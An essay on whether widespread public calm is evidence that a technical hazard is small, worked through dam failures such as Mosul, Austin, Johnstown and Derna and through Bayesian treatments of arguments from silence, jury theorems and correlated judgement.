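# How Much Public Calm Tells You About a Technical Risk

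## What public calm is and when it could be evidence

Most people cannot check for themselves whether a dam, a chemical or a new technology is dangerous, and most of the time they do not worry about it. *Lay calm* is the absence of widespread worry about a hazard among people without specialist knowledge of it. Some take lay calm as a sign that a hazard is small, reasoning that more people would be frightened if the danger were serious. Others give it no weight because the public has no way of knowing. Each side is right about some hazards. The question arises with asbestos, the ozone layer, epidemics and artificial intelligence, but a dam is a simpler first case.

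In March 2016 the Iraqi town of Wana, with around 10,000 inhabitants, lay just over ten kilometres downstream of Mosul Dam on the Tigris. The US Army Corps of Engineers had called it "the most dangerous dam in the world" because its foundation could erode. A breach would have hit the town within minutes, with a wave that experts thought could top 15 metres. Yet AFP's *Iraq town lives in shadow of world's 'most dangerous dam'* (2016) described children playing and cows grazing on the riverbank as usual. One civil servant put the warnings down to "media hype", and a shopkeeper reasoned that the authorities would have told people to leave. But a young man, Zyad Saeed, said that residents were very scared and that many were thinking of moving away. Suppose someone who knows nothing about dams hears the engineers' warning and then learns that the town is mostly carrying on. Should the second piece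 of news lower their estimate of the danger, and by how much?

Mosul Dam poses a *technical risk*, meaning a hazard whose size nobody can judge without specialist knowledge or measurement. The dam stands on hidden layers of gypsum, which dissolves in water, so crews have to keep pumping grout into the foundation (U.S. Army, *Mosul Dam Task Force celebrates mission completion*, 2019).

What residents can see may mislead them. In late 1909, two cracks, each about a sixteenth of an inch wide, opened down the full visible height of a new concrete dam above Austin, Pennsylvania. The designer, T. Chalkley Hatton, blamed concrete contracting in the cold. Kline, Alvi and Richards (2021), in *The 1911 Bayless Dam Failure*, think he was right and that the cracks probably had no bearing on what came later. A resident who worried about them would have missed the actual weakness, which was in the rock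 underneath, where clay filled the joints between layers. The dam slid on this rock in January 1910, by as much as 31 inches at the crest, and collapsed on September 30, 1911, killing 78 people. Even specialists disagreed at the time about how hard water pushes up on a dam from below, and the profession began to adopt its present method of calculating this only in the mid-1950s.

### Three measures of calm

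Before asking what the town's calm shows about the risk, the stranger has to establish that the town is calm. There are three ways to measure this, and they can give very different results. *Prompted concern* is the share of people who say they are worried when a pollster asks about a named hazard. *Salience* is how often people name the hazard unprompted, for instance as the country's most important problem. *Precautions taken* are steps such as moving house, buying insurance or planning a way out.

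Salience is especially easy to misread, because one poll question can make the public look calm when others reveal concern. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) examined the standard question, which asks for the most important problem facing the country today. In a telephone experiment with more than 1,000 adults, only 2% answered global warming or the environment. When the question stressed the consequences of doing nothing, 21% did, according to figures reported by The Journalist's Resource. And 76% wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into the issue.

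This may be partly because people answer such questions by looking at present conditions. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers mostly follow how bad things seem at the moment, even when pollsters ask for the most important "issue" instead of "problem". A danger some years off will then score low even among people who take it seriously. The question also makes hazards compete. Saeed in Wana had Islamic State on one side and the dam on the other, and he might not have mentioned the dam to a pollster who asked for Iraq's main problem.

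Precautions have a different weakness as evidence, because people take them only if they can afford them and expect them to help. Saeed was frightened but had not left. Wana's mayor told AFP that if the dam failed, "we will not survive anyway", and someone who believes that may do nothing even if they think the dam is unsafe. The opposite happened at Austin, where a poll would have counted the superintendent of the paper mill that owned the dam as calm. He said "I'm not exactly afraid of the dam", but wanted his family on the safe side of the hill in case it broke.

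People's precautions can also distort polls of their concern. The geographer Jared Diamond has claimed that when pollsters ask people downstream of a high dam about a burst, concern rises with closeness to the dam until a few miles away, then falls to zero right beneath it. He attributes this to psychological denial. The blogger jefftk (2011), in *Psychological Denial and Dams*, asked whether the most worried people had moved away. If so, they took the strongest precaution open to them, which also removed them from the poll. Diamond names no survey in the passage, so the pattern is in some doubt, but the problem applies to any poll of people who were free to leave.

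### Where calm comes from

Suppose the town really is calm. What the stranger can learn from that depends on how it got that way.

The public may be calm because somebody has investigated the risk and found little. The deputy head of Mosul Dam told AFP that staff had tested the foundations after Islamic State lost control of the site, and that nothing indicated a risk. The civil servant in Wana said people there were relying on Iraqi experts. This kind of calm is evidence about the risk if bad test results would have become public and alarmed people.

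People may also be calm because they have never heard of the danger. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Living with Dams* (2013) warns that dam failures can threaten "an often unaware public". Derna, in Libya, suffered severe floods in 1941, 1956, 1959 and 1968. Two dams built in the 1970s then made flooding a distant memory, and the growing city spread onto the old flood plain. *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)*, a case study, describes the newer residents as having a false sense of security. Observers had found cracks in the dams in 1998, and Italian engineers had recommended repairs that were never made. The civil engineer Abdelwanees Ashoor wrote that a big flood would be disastrous for the city, one of several expert warnings collected in PBS's *Experts had long warned 'consequences will be disastrous' if dams in Libya* (2023). Both dams failed in a storm in September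 2023. The confirmed death toll is 4,000, and the true toll is probably nearer 12,000. Some locals had also raised the alarm, so here too the public was not uniformly calm.

Officials and owners can reassure the public with or without good grounds. Johnstown, Pennsylvania, for example, lay below an old earthen dam owned by a club of wealthy Pittsburgh families. In 1880 the engineer John Fulton inspected the dam for the local ironworks and reported a large leak, inadequate repairs and no pipes for lowering the lake. The club's Benjamin Ruff replied, "You and your people are in no danger from our enterprise." According to American Heritage's *Run For Your Lives!* (1966), few people in the town took talk of the dam breaking seriously, partly because such powerful men owned it. The dam broke on May 31, 1889, killing more than 2,200 people.

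People can be reassured without anyone hiding anything. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, point out that the US flood insurance programme counts land behind a certified levee as outside the floodplain, although a flood bigger than the levee was designed for can still reach it. Reassurance also doesn't always work. Austin's mayor and police chief, both prominent employees of the mill, played the danger down, but many townspeople saw it and regularly said so. A visitor who spoke only to the officials would have wrongly reported that the town was calm.

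Some people are worried and hide it. On the afternoon of the Johnstown flood, when the streets were already under water but the dam was still standing, some of the families who left for high ground felt sheepish, dreading what the neighbours would think of them if nothing happened. Others may have stayed put for the same reason.

People also get used to a hazard. Victor Heiser, who survived the Johnstown flood, recalled in a National Park Service account that the townspeople "grew calloused to the possibility of danger". A few hours before the dam broke, an assistant ticket agent at the railway station showed two men a telegraphed warning that it was in danger. The agent testified in the National Park Service's *Moore statement* that the men laughed and called it the same old story.

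Getting used to a dam is partly reasonable, because each season it holds is some evidence that it will keep holding. But the evidence covers only the conditions the dam has been through. George Bayless, the owner of the Austin mill, let the damaged reservoir partly refill and declared that this had "practically proved" the footing secure. Heavy rain filled it almost to the spillway crest in mid-September 1911, and the dam failed about two weeks later. At the Mosul dam, a man named Marwan told the German broadcaster DW about television reports that it would collapse at eight one morning. He waited with colleagues in an underground office, and nothing happened. This showed that the television forecast was wrong, but it was little evidence against the engineers' concern about slow erosion.

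The last cause is a belief that others are fixing the problem. Just before AFP's visit, Iraq had signed a $300 million repair contract with the Italian company Trevi. Between 2016 and 2019, the repair project put more than 40,000 cubic metres of grout into the foundation. The dam is still working, and in October 2026 the Iraqi agency Noon News reported a routine increase in flow that called for no evacuation warnings (*Mosul Dam Raises Its Water Releases to 750 Cubic Metres per Second*, 2026). Residents of Wana who expected no disaster therefore turned out right about the outcome, though they may have been wrong about the dam's condition in 2016. Calm can be a better guide to how likely harm is once people have responded to a hazard than to how dangerous the hazard is if everyone leaves it alone.

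Only some of these causes depend on how large the hazard is. Inspection does, if the inspectors are competent and free to speak. Reassurance does only if the person giving it would have said something different about a bad dam, and Ruff probably wouldn't have. Habit and embarrassment have little to do with the state of the foundation. Ignorance is informative only to the extent that people would have heard about a serious danger. Repairs are hard to interpret because people tend to start them in response to a serious hazard.

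### A small sum

We can use probability theory to make this exact. In an invented example, engineers have publicly said that 100 dams are cracked, and 20 of those dams are unsafe. The *base rate* is how often hazards of a given kind turn out to be serious, before considering any evidence about a particular one. Here it is 20%, which gives prior odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Now suppose that the town below is calm in 45% of the cases where the dam is unsafe, and in 90% of the cases where it is sound. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed calm if the hazard is serious, divided by its probability if it is not. Here it is 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that calm is no evidence at all, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of safety. The rule for combining the two is:

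posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by one half gives odds of 1 to 8, which is a probability of one in nine. Learning that the town is calm therefore lowers the stranger's estimate from 20% to about 11%. Counting dams gives the same result. Nine of the 20 unsafe dams and 72 of the 80 sound ones have calm towns below them, so 9 of the 81 dams above calm towns, or one in nine, are unsafe.

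The ratio depends on why the town is calm. If the residents have never heard of the cracks, they will be calm 90% of the time whatever the state of the dam, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. If they hired their own engineer and would be calm only 9% of the time when the dam is unsafe, the ratio is 0.1 and the estimate falls to about 2.4%. The ratio can also exceed 1. If the owner works harder to reassure the town as the dam gets worse, the residents might be calm 95% of the time when the dam is unsafe and 90% of the time when it is sound. Calm is then very weak evidence of danger, and the estimate rises to about 21%.

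In all four towns, we would expect people to be calm if the dam were sound, yet the estimate ranges from 2.4% to 21%. How calm people are matters less than how much less calm they would have been if the danger were real. The choice of measure matters for the same reason. If hardly anyone names a future danger as the country's main problem even when it is serious, then a salience of 2% has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

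For Wana the ratio was probably slightly below 1. The staff's tests provided some evidence. The shopkeeper reasoned that the authorities would have warned people of any danger, but that depends on their willingness to alarm people, and local authorities were already playing down assessments that the prime minister's office took seriously.

### Belief, action and legitimacy

A stranger who estimates an 11% chance of harm still has to decide what to do about it, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds. The US embassy said that between 500,000 and 1.47 million Iraqis in the areas most exposed to the flood wave would probably not survive without evacuation. At the lower figure, even a 1% chance of a breach with no evacuation means 5,000 expected deaths. A government could therefore accept Wana's calm as mild evidence of safety and still sign the repair contract.

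Who gets to decide is a question of legitimacy, and it arose at both of these dams. Daniel Morrell, who ran the Johnstown ironworks, offered to share the cost of a way to lower the lake. The club declined, and the people downstream could not overrule it. At Austin, the state water commission's authority ended about a mile below the dam, and the commission did not know that anyone had built it. Hatton later supported state supervision of dams. People who live below a dam may have a right to demand or refuse repairs, whether or not they understand the rock it stands on. If their calm amounts to consent, that bears on what others may do to them, but it does not make the dam less likely to fail.

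## When silence about a hazard is evidence against it

Estimating how often a town stays calm below an unsafe dam requires working out how news of the danger would have reached it. Historians face a similar problem when a chronicle omits an event they would expect it to mention. Concluding that the event never happened is an *argument from silence*. Such arguments have a poor reputation, but the popular maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false as a general rule. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, appealed to it in 2002 when UN inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The maxim is nearly true in many particular cases, though, and public calm about a technical risk is often one of them.

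### Why missing evidence counts

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tracks appear after 60% of the nights when a bear visits, and something resembling them appears after 1% of the nights when none does. The snow is then clean after 40% of the nights with a bear and 99% of the nights without. Clean snow has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4, so it is evidence that no bear came. If tracks would be evidence of a bear, their absence must be at least some evidence against one.

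Silence about a hazard is evidence against it only if somebody has looked for the hazard. A person who stays indoors with the curtains drawn will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear came, and so learns nothing from their absence. Stephens likewise argues that if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that there are none.

The strength of evidence from absence depends mainly on how good the search was. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) adapts a model by the philosopher Elliott Sober to compare archaeology with fossil hunting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misleading stray trace exists even if the hypothesis is false. If a search had only a 10% chance of finding a trace that was there, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.91, which is hardly any evidence against the hypothesis. If the search had an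 80% chance, the ratio is about 0.22.

A lack of fossils is usually weaker evidence of absence than a lack of remains at an excavated town, because towns leave so much pottery. The coelacanth, a fish, disappears from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought it extinct until people found living ones in the 20th century. In the early 1930s, the archaeologist Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many scholars that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua had not happened. But even a thorough dig is evidence mainly about the place where people dug. For years archaeologists thought that nobody had lived in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, because many sites had turned up nothing older. Finds at other sites have since put that in serious doubt.

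Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. This is a problem for a rule that absence counts only if the evidence was highly expected, but less of a problem for likelihood ratios, which have no such threshold. A ratio of 0.91 is still weak evidence, and several independent ratios like it can combine into stronger evidence.

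Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, extend the reasoning from missing observations to missing arguments. In one of their examples, a person leaves a fan on overnight because they know of no good reason to think it is dangerous. They prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower its probability under fairly weak conditions, mainly that the claim is more probable the more good arguments for it exist, and that people are more likely to find one if there are more to find. They also warn that the person must count the missing arguments on the other side, which matters for new hazards. If nobody has a good argument either that a new solvent is dangerous or that it is safe, the most likely explanation may be that nobody has studied it.

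### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people have never looked for evidence about a solvent or a dam. They rely on others to look, and assume that any bad news would have reached them. Goldberg (2011) used this assumption as a chapter title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. His 2010 book, *Relying on Others*, sets out conditions under which it leads to knowledge. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains these conditions through Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears someone say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the *New York Times* would have reported it. Her reasoning is sound if five conditions hold, and each is harder to meet for a technical hazard.

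Silence about a hazard is evidence against it only if some source reports on that kind of hazard. Many newspapers report on wars, but the source for a technical hazard might be a safety regulator, a university department or a specialist journalist, and sometimes there isn't one. At Austin the obvious source was the state water commission, which did not know that the dam existed.

The source also needs good *coverage*, which is how reliably a community's experts and media would find and report a given kind of fact. Coverage can vary from subject to subject within one newspaper. In Bayruns García's other example, a white industrial worker called Jim hears a colleague in 1980s Detroit say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim decides that this can't be true, since the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The colleague is right, and racial injustice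 has made Jim's sources unreliable on the subject. Jim reasons in the same way as Victoria, but his sources have worse coverage. A paper that would certainly report an explosion at a chemical plant may be much less likely to discover that the plant is slowly contaminating the groundwater. Coverage can be poor even for a very common product, as it long was for asbestos.

Silence about a hazard is evidence against it only if the source has had enough time to find and report it. Victoria can expect to hear about a war within about an hour, but she can't expect a regulator to find a slow poison that quickly.

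Silence about a hazard is evidence against it only if the source was actually silent. That was not the case at Wana, where American engineers had already warned publicly about the dam. The shopkeeper there treated the authorities' silence as if no other source had spoken. Once a warning is out, people who want to stay calm need some reason to think it is wrong, because they can no longer rely on having heard nothing.

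Finally, the report has to be one the hearer would come across. Victoria, for example, needs a working internet connection. A warning about a dam may sit in an engineering journal or a consultant's file that nobody in the town will open. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first finds it, as when national news agencies pass on what a global agency has learned from its reporters.

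Goldberg separates knowing something in this way from having good grounds for believing it. To have good grounds, Victoria has to be sensitive to whether her society makes the five conditions likely. She can have good grounds and still be wrong, for instance if Canada has declared war but the *Times* can't report it for an hour. People who reason well from silence can miss a hazard in the same way.

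Someone who lives below a dam is less able than Victoria to judge the coverage. Victoria has read newspapers for years and knows how they treat wars, but the resident may not know who inspects dams, how often, or what happens to the results.

In simpler cases people do seem to weigh missing evidence sensibly. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing arguments were from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence scored only slightly higher than those from negative evidence (4.53 against 4.27). The reliability of the source made far more difference (5.58 for reliable sources against 3.21 for unreliable ones). They also describe a staff picnic whose organiser reports that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has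 replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. For a chemical, the equivalent question is how many of the tests that could reveal harm have been done.

### The chain from detection to alarm

Public calm is a step further removed from a hazard than a newspaper's silence, because people also have to react to what they read. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed for handling such chains in historical documents. It multiplies three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that they wrote it down if they noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to historians if they wrote it down. The product is roughly the probability that historians would have the evidence if the event happened. Starting from even odds, finding no record raises the probability that the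 event never happened to 79% if each of the three probabilities is 0.9, but to less than 60% if each is 0.67.

Longer chains are weaker still. Milstead applies the method to the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospel of John, because the historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to it. The argument works only if Papias and Eusebius would each have noticed the fact and recorded it, and if both records would have survived. Those six steps must each have a probability of 0.95 for the argument to reach the 79% that three steps reach at 0.9.

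For a technical hazard to cause public alarm, four things usually have to happen. Specialists detect it, they publish what they found, the media carry the story, and the public takes it in and reacts. Suppose that a hazard has a 10% chance of being serious, and that the public becomes alarmed about 5% of hazards that are not. If the hazard is serious, let the four steps have probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Then:

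probability of alarm = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14

The public stays calm about 86% of serious hazards and 95% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.86 / 0.95, or about 0.91. Out of 1,000 such hazards, 100 are serious, and the public is calm about 86 of those and 855 of the other 900. Of the 941 hazards that people are calm about, 86 are serious, so public calm lowers the estimated probability that a hazard is serious only from 10% to 9.1%.

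If every step has a probability of 0.95, a serious hazard leads to alarm about 81% of the time, and calm lowers the estimate to about 2%. The table adds two cases in between.

| Case | Detect | Publish | Media carry | Public reacts | Alarm if serious | Estimate after calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chain | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 9.1% |
| Public reacts to every report | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 28% | 7.8% |
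| Media and public never miss anything | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 56% | 4.9% |
| Strong chain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% | 2.1% |

Even if the public reacted to every report, its calm would not be strong evidence if the other steps stayed weak. The third row also shows the effect of checking directly whether specialists have published a warning, instead of relying on the media and the public. If specialists raise false alarms at the same 5% rate, finding no warning lowers the estimate to 4.9%, a much bigger change than public calm produces in the weak chain.

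Alarm would have been more informative than calm here. With the weak chain, public alarm would have raised the estimate from 10% to about 24%, because alarm is nearly three times as common when the hazard is serious. When alarm is rare, calm is likely whether or not the hazard is serious, so it can't change the estimate much.

The calculation leaves out the chance that a serious hazard also sets off a mistaken alarm, perhaps over the wrong fault, before anyone has found the real one. If mistaken alarms occur 5% of the time for serious and harmless hazards alike, they cancel out, and the likelihood ratio is the probability that the chain breaks. That probability is 0.86 for the weak chain, so the estimate falls to 8.7% instead of 9.1%.

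A larger difficulty is justifying the four probabilities. According to Wallach, the philosopher Michael Strevens replied to Sober that missing evidence is often not objective evidence, because its strength depends on background assumptions that scientists can dispute. The same applies to public calm. Someone who puts each step at 0.9 will lower a 10% estimate to about 4% on learning that the public is calm, while someone who puts each at 0.5 will lower it only to 9.9%. They may agree about the polls and the arithmetic and disagree only about how well specialists and journalists do their jobs. The probability of the last step is also much lower if the pollster measures salience instead of prompted concern.

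### Silence with a motive

The chain can break by accident or neglect, as in the cases so far, but someone can also break it on purpose. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will be clean whether or not a bear has visited, so someone who knows about the friend learns nothing from clean snow. Public calm is uninformative in the same way when a company hides its test results. If the chance of publication in the weak chain drops from 0.8 to 0.1, a serious hazard has less than a 2% chance of causing alarm through that chain.

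Silence can also be evidence of danger, if the silent party was asked directly and would have liked to give a reassuring answer. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models this with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The variables are whether the claim is true, whether the source has the expertise to know, what the source believes, the direction and strength of its bias, and how much it stands to lose by saying something false. In the model, a source whose belief matches its bias says what it believes. If the two conflict, the source lies when it has little to lose by lying and stays silent when it has a lot to lose. A source may also be silent because it lacks the expertise to form a belief, which is a more innocent explanation.

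In an invented example, a manufacturer wants people to believe that its product is safe, but faces heavy penalties for lying. There is a 10% chance that the product is dangerous and an 80% chance that the company has tested it properly. When asked whether the product is safe, the company says yes if its tests were good and otherwise says nothing. It will therefore always be silent about a dangerous product, but silent about a safe one only in the 20% of cases where it hasn't done the tests. The likelihood ratio of silence is 1 / 0.2, or 5, so silence raises the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 36%. If there is only a 20% chance that the company has tested the product, the ratio is 1.25 and the estimate rises to about 12%. If the company can lie without penalty, it will call the product safe whatever it knows, so its answer is no evidence.

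Young and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They gave 325 British participants dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. When the politician would have wanted to say yes, participants took the silence as a sign that the reform had failed. They drew a stronger conclusion if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and if the question was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. The model, which used starting estimates from another 49 people, accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues.

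Another of their experiments, with 185 participants, fitted the model less well. It concerned an office worker, Keith, who said nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl had committed some misconduct. The model predicted that if Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence would be the strongest evidence of Carl's innocence when Keith worked with him every day and was speaking at an official enquiry. Participants instead gave the silence more weight when Keith rarely saw Carl at work, and when the question came up at a party. The researchers suggest that people also expected some loyalty between colleagues, but had not found a version of the model that reproduced the results.

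An engineer who suspects a fault may keep quiet to protect colleagues, and one who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to keep quiet whatever the tests found, so neither silence is much evidence of safety. A company's silence also means little until someone asks about the hazard, because a company with a safe product may never bring up danger. An outsider may learn more about the hazard by asking the company than by polling its customers.

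### Calm before the harm could show

Goldberg's condition about time can determine whether calm is strong evidence against a hazard or almost none. Suppose that a chemical causes a disease that rarely appears until 20 years after exposure. Publication, media coverage and public reaction each have a probability of 0.95 once specialists have detected the harm, but five years after the chemical goes on sale, they have only a 5% chance of having detected it. Taking the likelihood ratio as the probability that the chain breaks, calm at that point lowers a 10% estimate of the probability of harm to 9.6%. Calm lowers the same estimate to 6% if the chance of detection has reached 50% after 25 years, and to 2% if it has reached 95% after 40 years.

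The first five quiet years together are very weak evidence against the hazard, so counting each one as fresh evidence would be a mistake. Better tests can shorten the wait. If an animal experiment could reveal the disease within two years, and somebody has run it, silence after three years is much stronger evidence.

Evidence from silence can also go out of date. Stephens notes that a claim of missing evidence should state the period it covers, such as no bear tracks within the past week. If an inspector found no cracks in a dam in spring, that is little evidence about whether one opened in summer. Similarly, a factory that was safe at low output may not be safe after it expands.

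Some hazards do no early harm that the public could notice. If a chemical makes people ill slowly, doctors can count the patients while there is still time to protect others. But the first harm a dam does to people downstream may be the flood itself. Only people who measure the foundation can raise the alarm earlier, so decades of calm in the town are little evidence that the dam is safe unless someone has been taking those measurements and would have published a bad result.

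## Whether many calm people count for more than one

In a calm town, thousands of people have each judged, however roughly, that they are safe enough where they are. Each may know little about dams, but small amounts of knowledge can add up. A stranger might therefore expect to learn more from hearing that 10,000 people are calm than from hearing that one person is.

### The case for counting heads

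The best-known result that supports giving more weight to larger groups is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

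Suppose each judge is right 51% of the time. A majority of 101 such judges is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. But adding judges magnifies a slight tendency to error just as much. If each judge is right 49% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right only about 26% of the time.

Philosophers of religion have long debated a similar appeal to numbers. *Common consent arguments* treat widespread belief in God as evidence that God exists. Linda Zagzebski defends a version based on self-trust. She argues that we all have to trust our own faculties without first proving them reliable, and that because other people's faculties are much like ours, another person's belief gives us some reason to share it. Thomas Kelly asks instead what best explains why so many people hold the belief, and whether its truth is part of the explanation. In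 a passage that Alves and Posselt quote in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he points out that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had recently been twice as high. A few people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who took it from others.

The two views are compatible if Zagzebski's reason is only a starting point, and facts about how people formed their beliefs can weaken it. Kelly's point about birth rates applies to hazards too. Derna's population grew after its dams were built, which added calm residents but no evidence that the dams were sound.

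### Being right about most hazards

People can meet Condorcet's condition of being right more than half the time and still be wrong about most serious hazards, because most hazards are minor and most people are calm about most of them. Suppose that 10% of hazards are serious, and that each person stays calm about 95% of hazards, whether serious or minor. Each person is then right about 86% of all hazards, but only 5% of the serious ones. A large majority of such people would be wrong about practically any given serious hazard. Their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they are just as likely to be calm about a serious hazard as about a minor one.

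A majority is reliable about dangerous dams only if its members are right more often than not about dangerous dams in particular. Someone who knows the exact share of calm people can sometimes tell an unsafe dam from a sound one even when most people are calm below both. If 95% of people were calm below sound dams and 90% below unsafe ones, a poll of 1,001 independent people would nearly always show which kind of dam it was. In practice, though, the share of calm people differs between towns by more than five percentage points for reasons unrelated to their dams, such as a reassuring mayor or a recent flood.

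The theorem's assumptions also imply that people will disagree a lot. If 1,001 independent people are each right 51% of the time, about 510 of them should be right, give or take 30. A poll in which 801 of them are calm doesn't fit those assumptions. Either these people are right much more than 51% of the time, or something other than the hazard is making them agree. For a technical risk that they have no means of assessing, a shared cause is the more likely explanation.

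### What shared causes do to the numbers

People who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about the question. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example in which Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and everyone else judges it to be male, the two answers are equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Likewise, if everyone below a dam reasons that it has held so far, the town has one argument that the dam is safe, however many people use it.

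Most shared causes are weaker than this, and a standard formula from statistics shows how much they matter. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's judgements of the same hazard, with 0 meaning that they err independently and 1 meaning that they always agree. The average of *n* such judgements is as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

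With 1,001 people and a correlation *r* of 0.1, the effective number of independent people is 1,001 / 101, or about 10. Polling a million people would still give about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / *r*. If the correlation is only 0.01, the 1,001 people count as about 91.

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in everyday life, yet it removes most of the gain in accuracy that Condorcet's theorem predicts for large groups. If each person is right 51% of the time, a majority with an effective number of 10 is right only about 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 74% if their judgments were independent. That is still better than one person. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from jury theorems: when dependence is moderate, even the lower limit on a group's competence is above the competence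 of its average member. Numbers therefore still count for something when people's judgments are dependent, but going from ten people to ten million may add very little.

A further theorem shows that even very large groups are limited by their shared evidence, which sometimes misleads most people who see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people judge independently given their shared circumstances, the majority in a huge group is right whenever those circumstances favour the truth and half the time when they are neutral. Suppose the evidence the public can see favours the truth for 70% of hazards, is misleading for 20%, and is neutral for 10%. Then even an enormous public will be right about only 75% of them. At Austin the visible cracks suggested the wrong fault, and more people looking at them would not have found the clay underneath.

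### Followers who add nothing

Copying is the extreme case of dependence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from hearing that the followers share it, even though they are as reliable as he is. The same goes for a rumour heard from four people who all got it from one source.

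Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose an official is calm about 30% of unsafe dams and 90% of sound ones, so that the official's calm has a ratio of 1/3. To add a resident's calm, we multiply by a second ratio:

P(resident calm, if official calm and dam unsafe) / P(resident calm, if official calm and dam sound)

If the resident always copies the official, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and the resident's calm adds no evidence. A resident who copies the official only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds none if that rate is the same for unsafe dams as for sound ones. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

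But the calm of a resident who sometimes notices trouble adds some evidence. Suppose that when the official is calm, the resident is also calm in 80% of cases where the dam is sound but only 60% where it is unsafe. The resident's ratio is then 0.75, and the combined ratio falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If the initial chance of danger is 20%, the official's calm alone lowers the estimate to 7.7%, and the resident's calm lowers it further to 5.9%. Goldman describes two ways people can gain this partial independence. They may have their own evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or they may critically check the first person's reasons.

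The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume one expert's opinion does not affect another's. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. It is a worse default for the general public, who mostly learn about a technical risk from a few officials and news reports.

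David Coady rejects Goldman's principle. In *When experts disagree*, he gives a qualified defence of counting how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt illustrate his reasoning with a weather forecast. If many sensible people believe the forecast only because a certain meteorologist made it, their agreement may still be evidence, because they chose whom to follow and may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

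Jennifer Lackey argues that people can rely on a source *autonomously*, by judging how reliable it is and watching for signs that it is wrong. She thinks their agreement then counts even if they got the belief entirely from that source. People who merely parrot a source add nothing, but in her view this is because they are not forming beliefs rationally, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

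Barnett tests these replies on a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. For illustration, suppose that each question has two possible answers and that Beth is right five times out of six, or 83%. If Chad copies blindly, their shared answer is still 83% likely to be right. If he checks her work, catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If he solves the problem independently and is as good as Beth, the figure is 96%.

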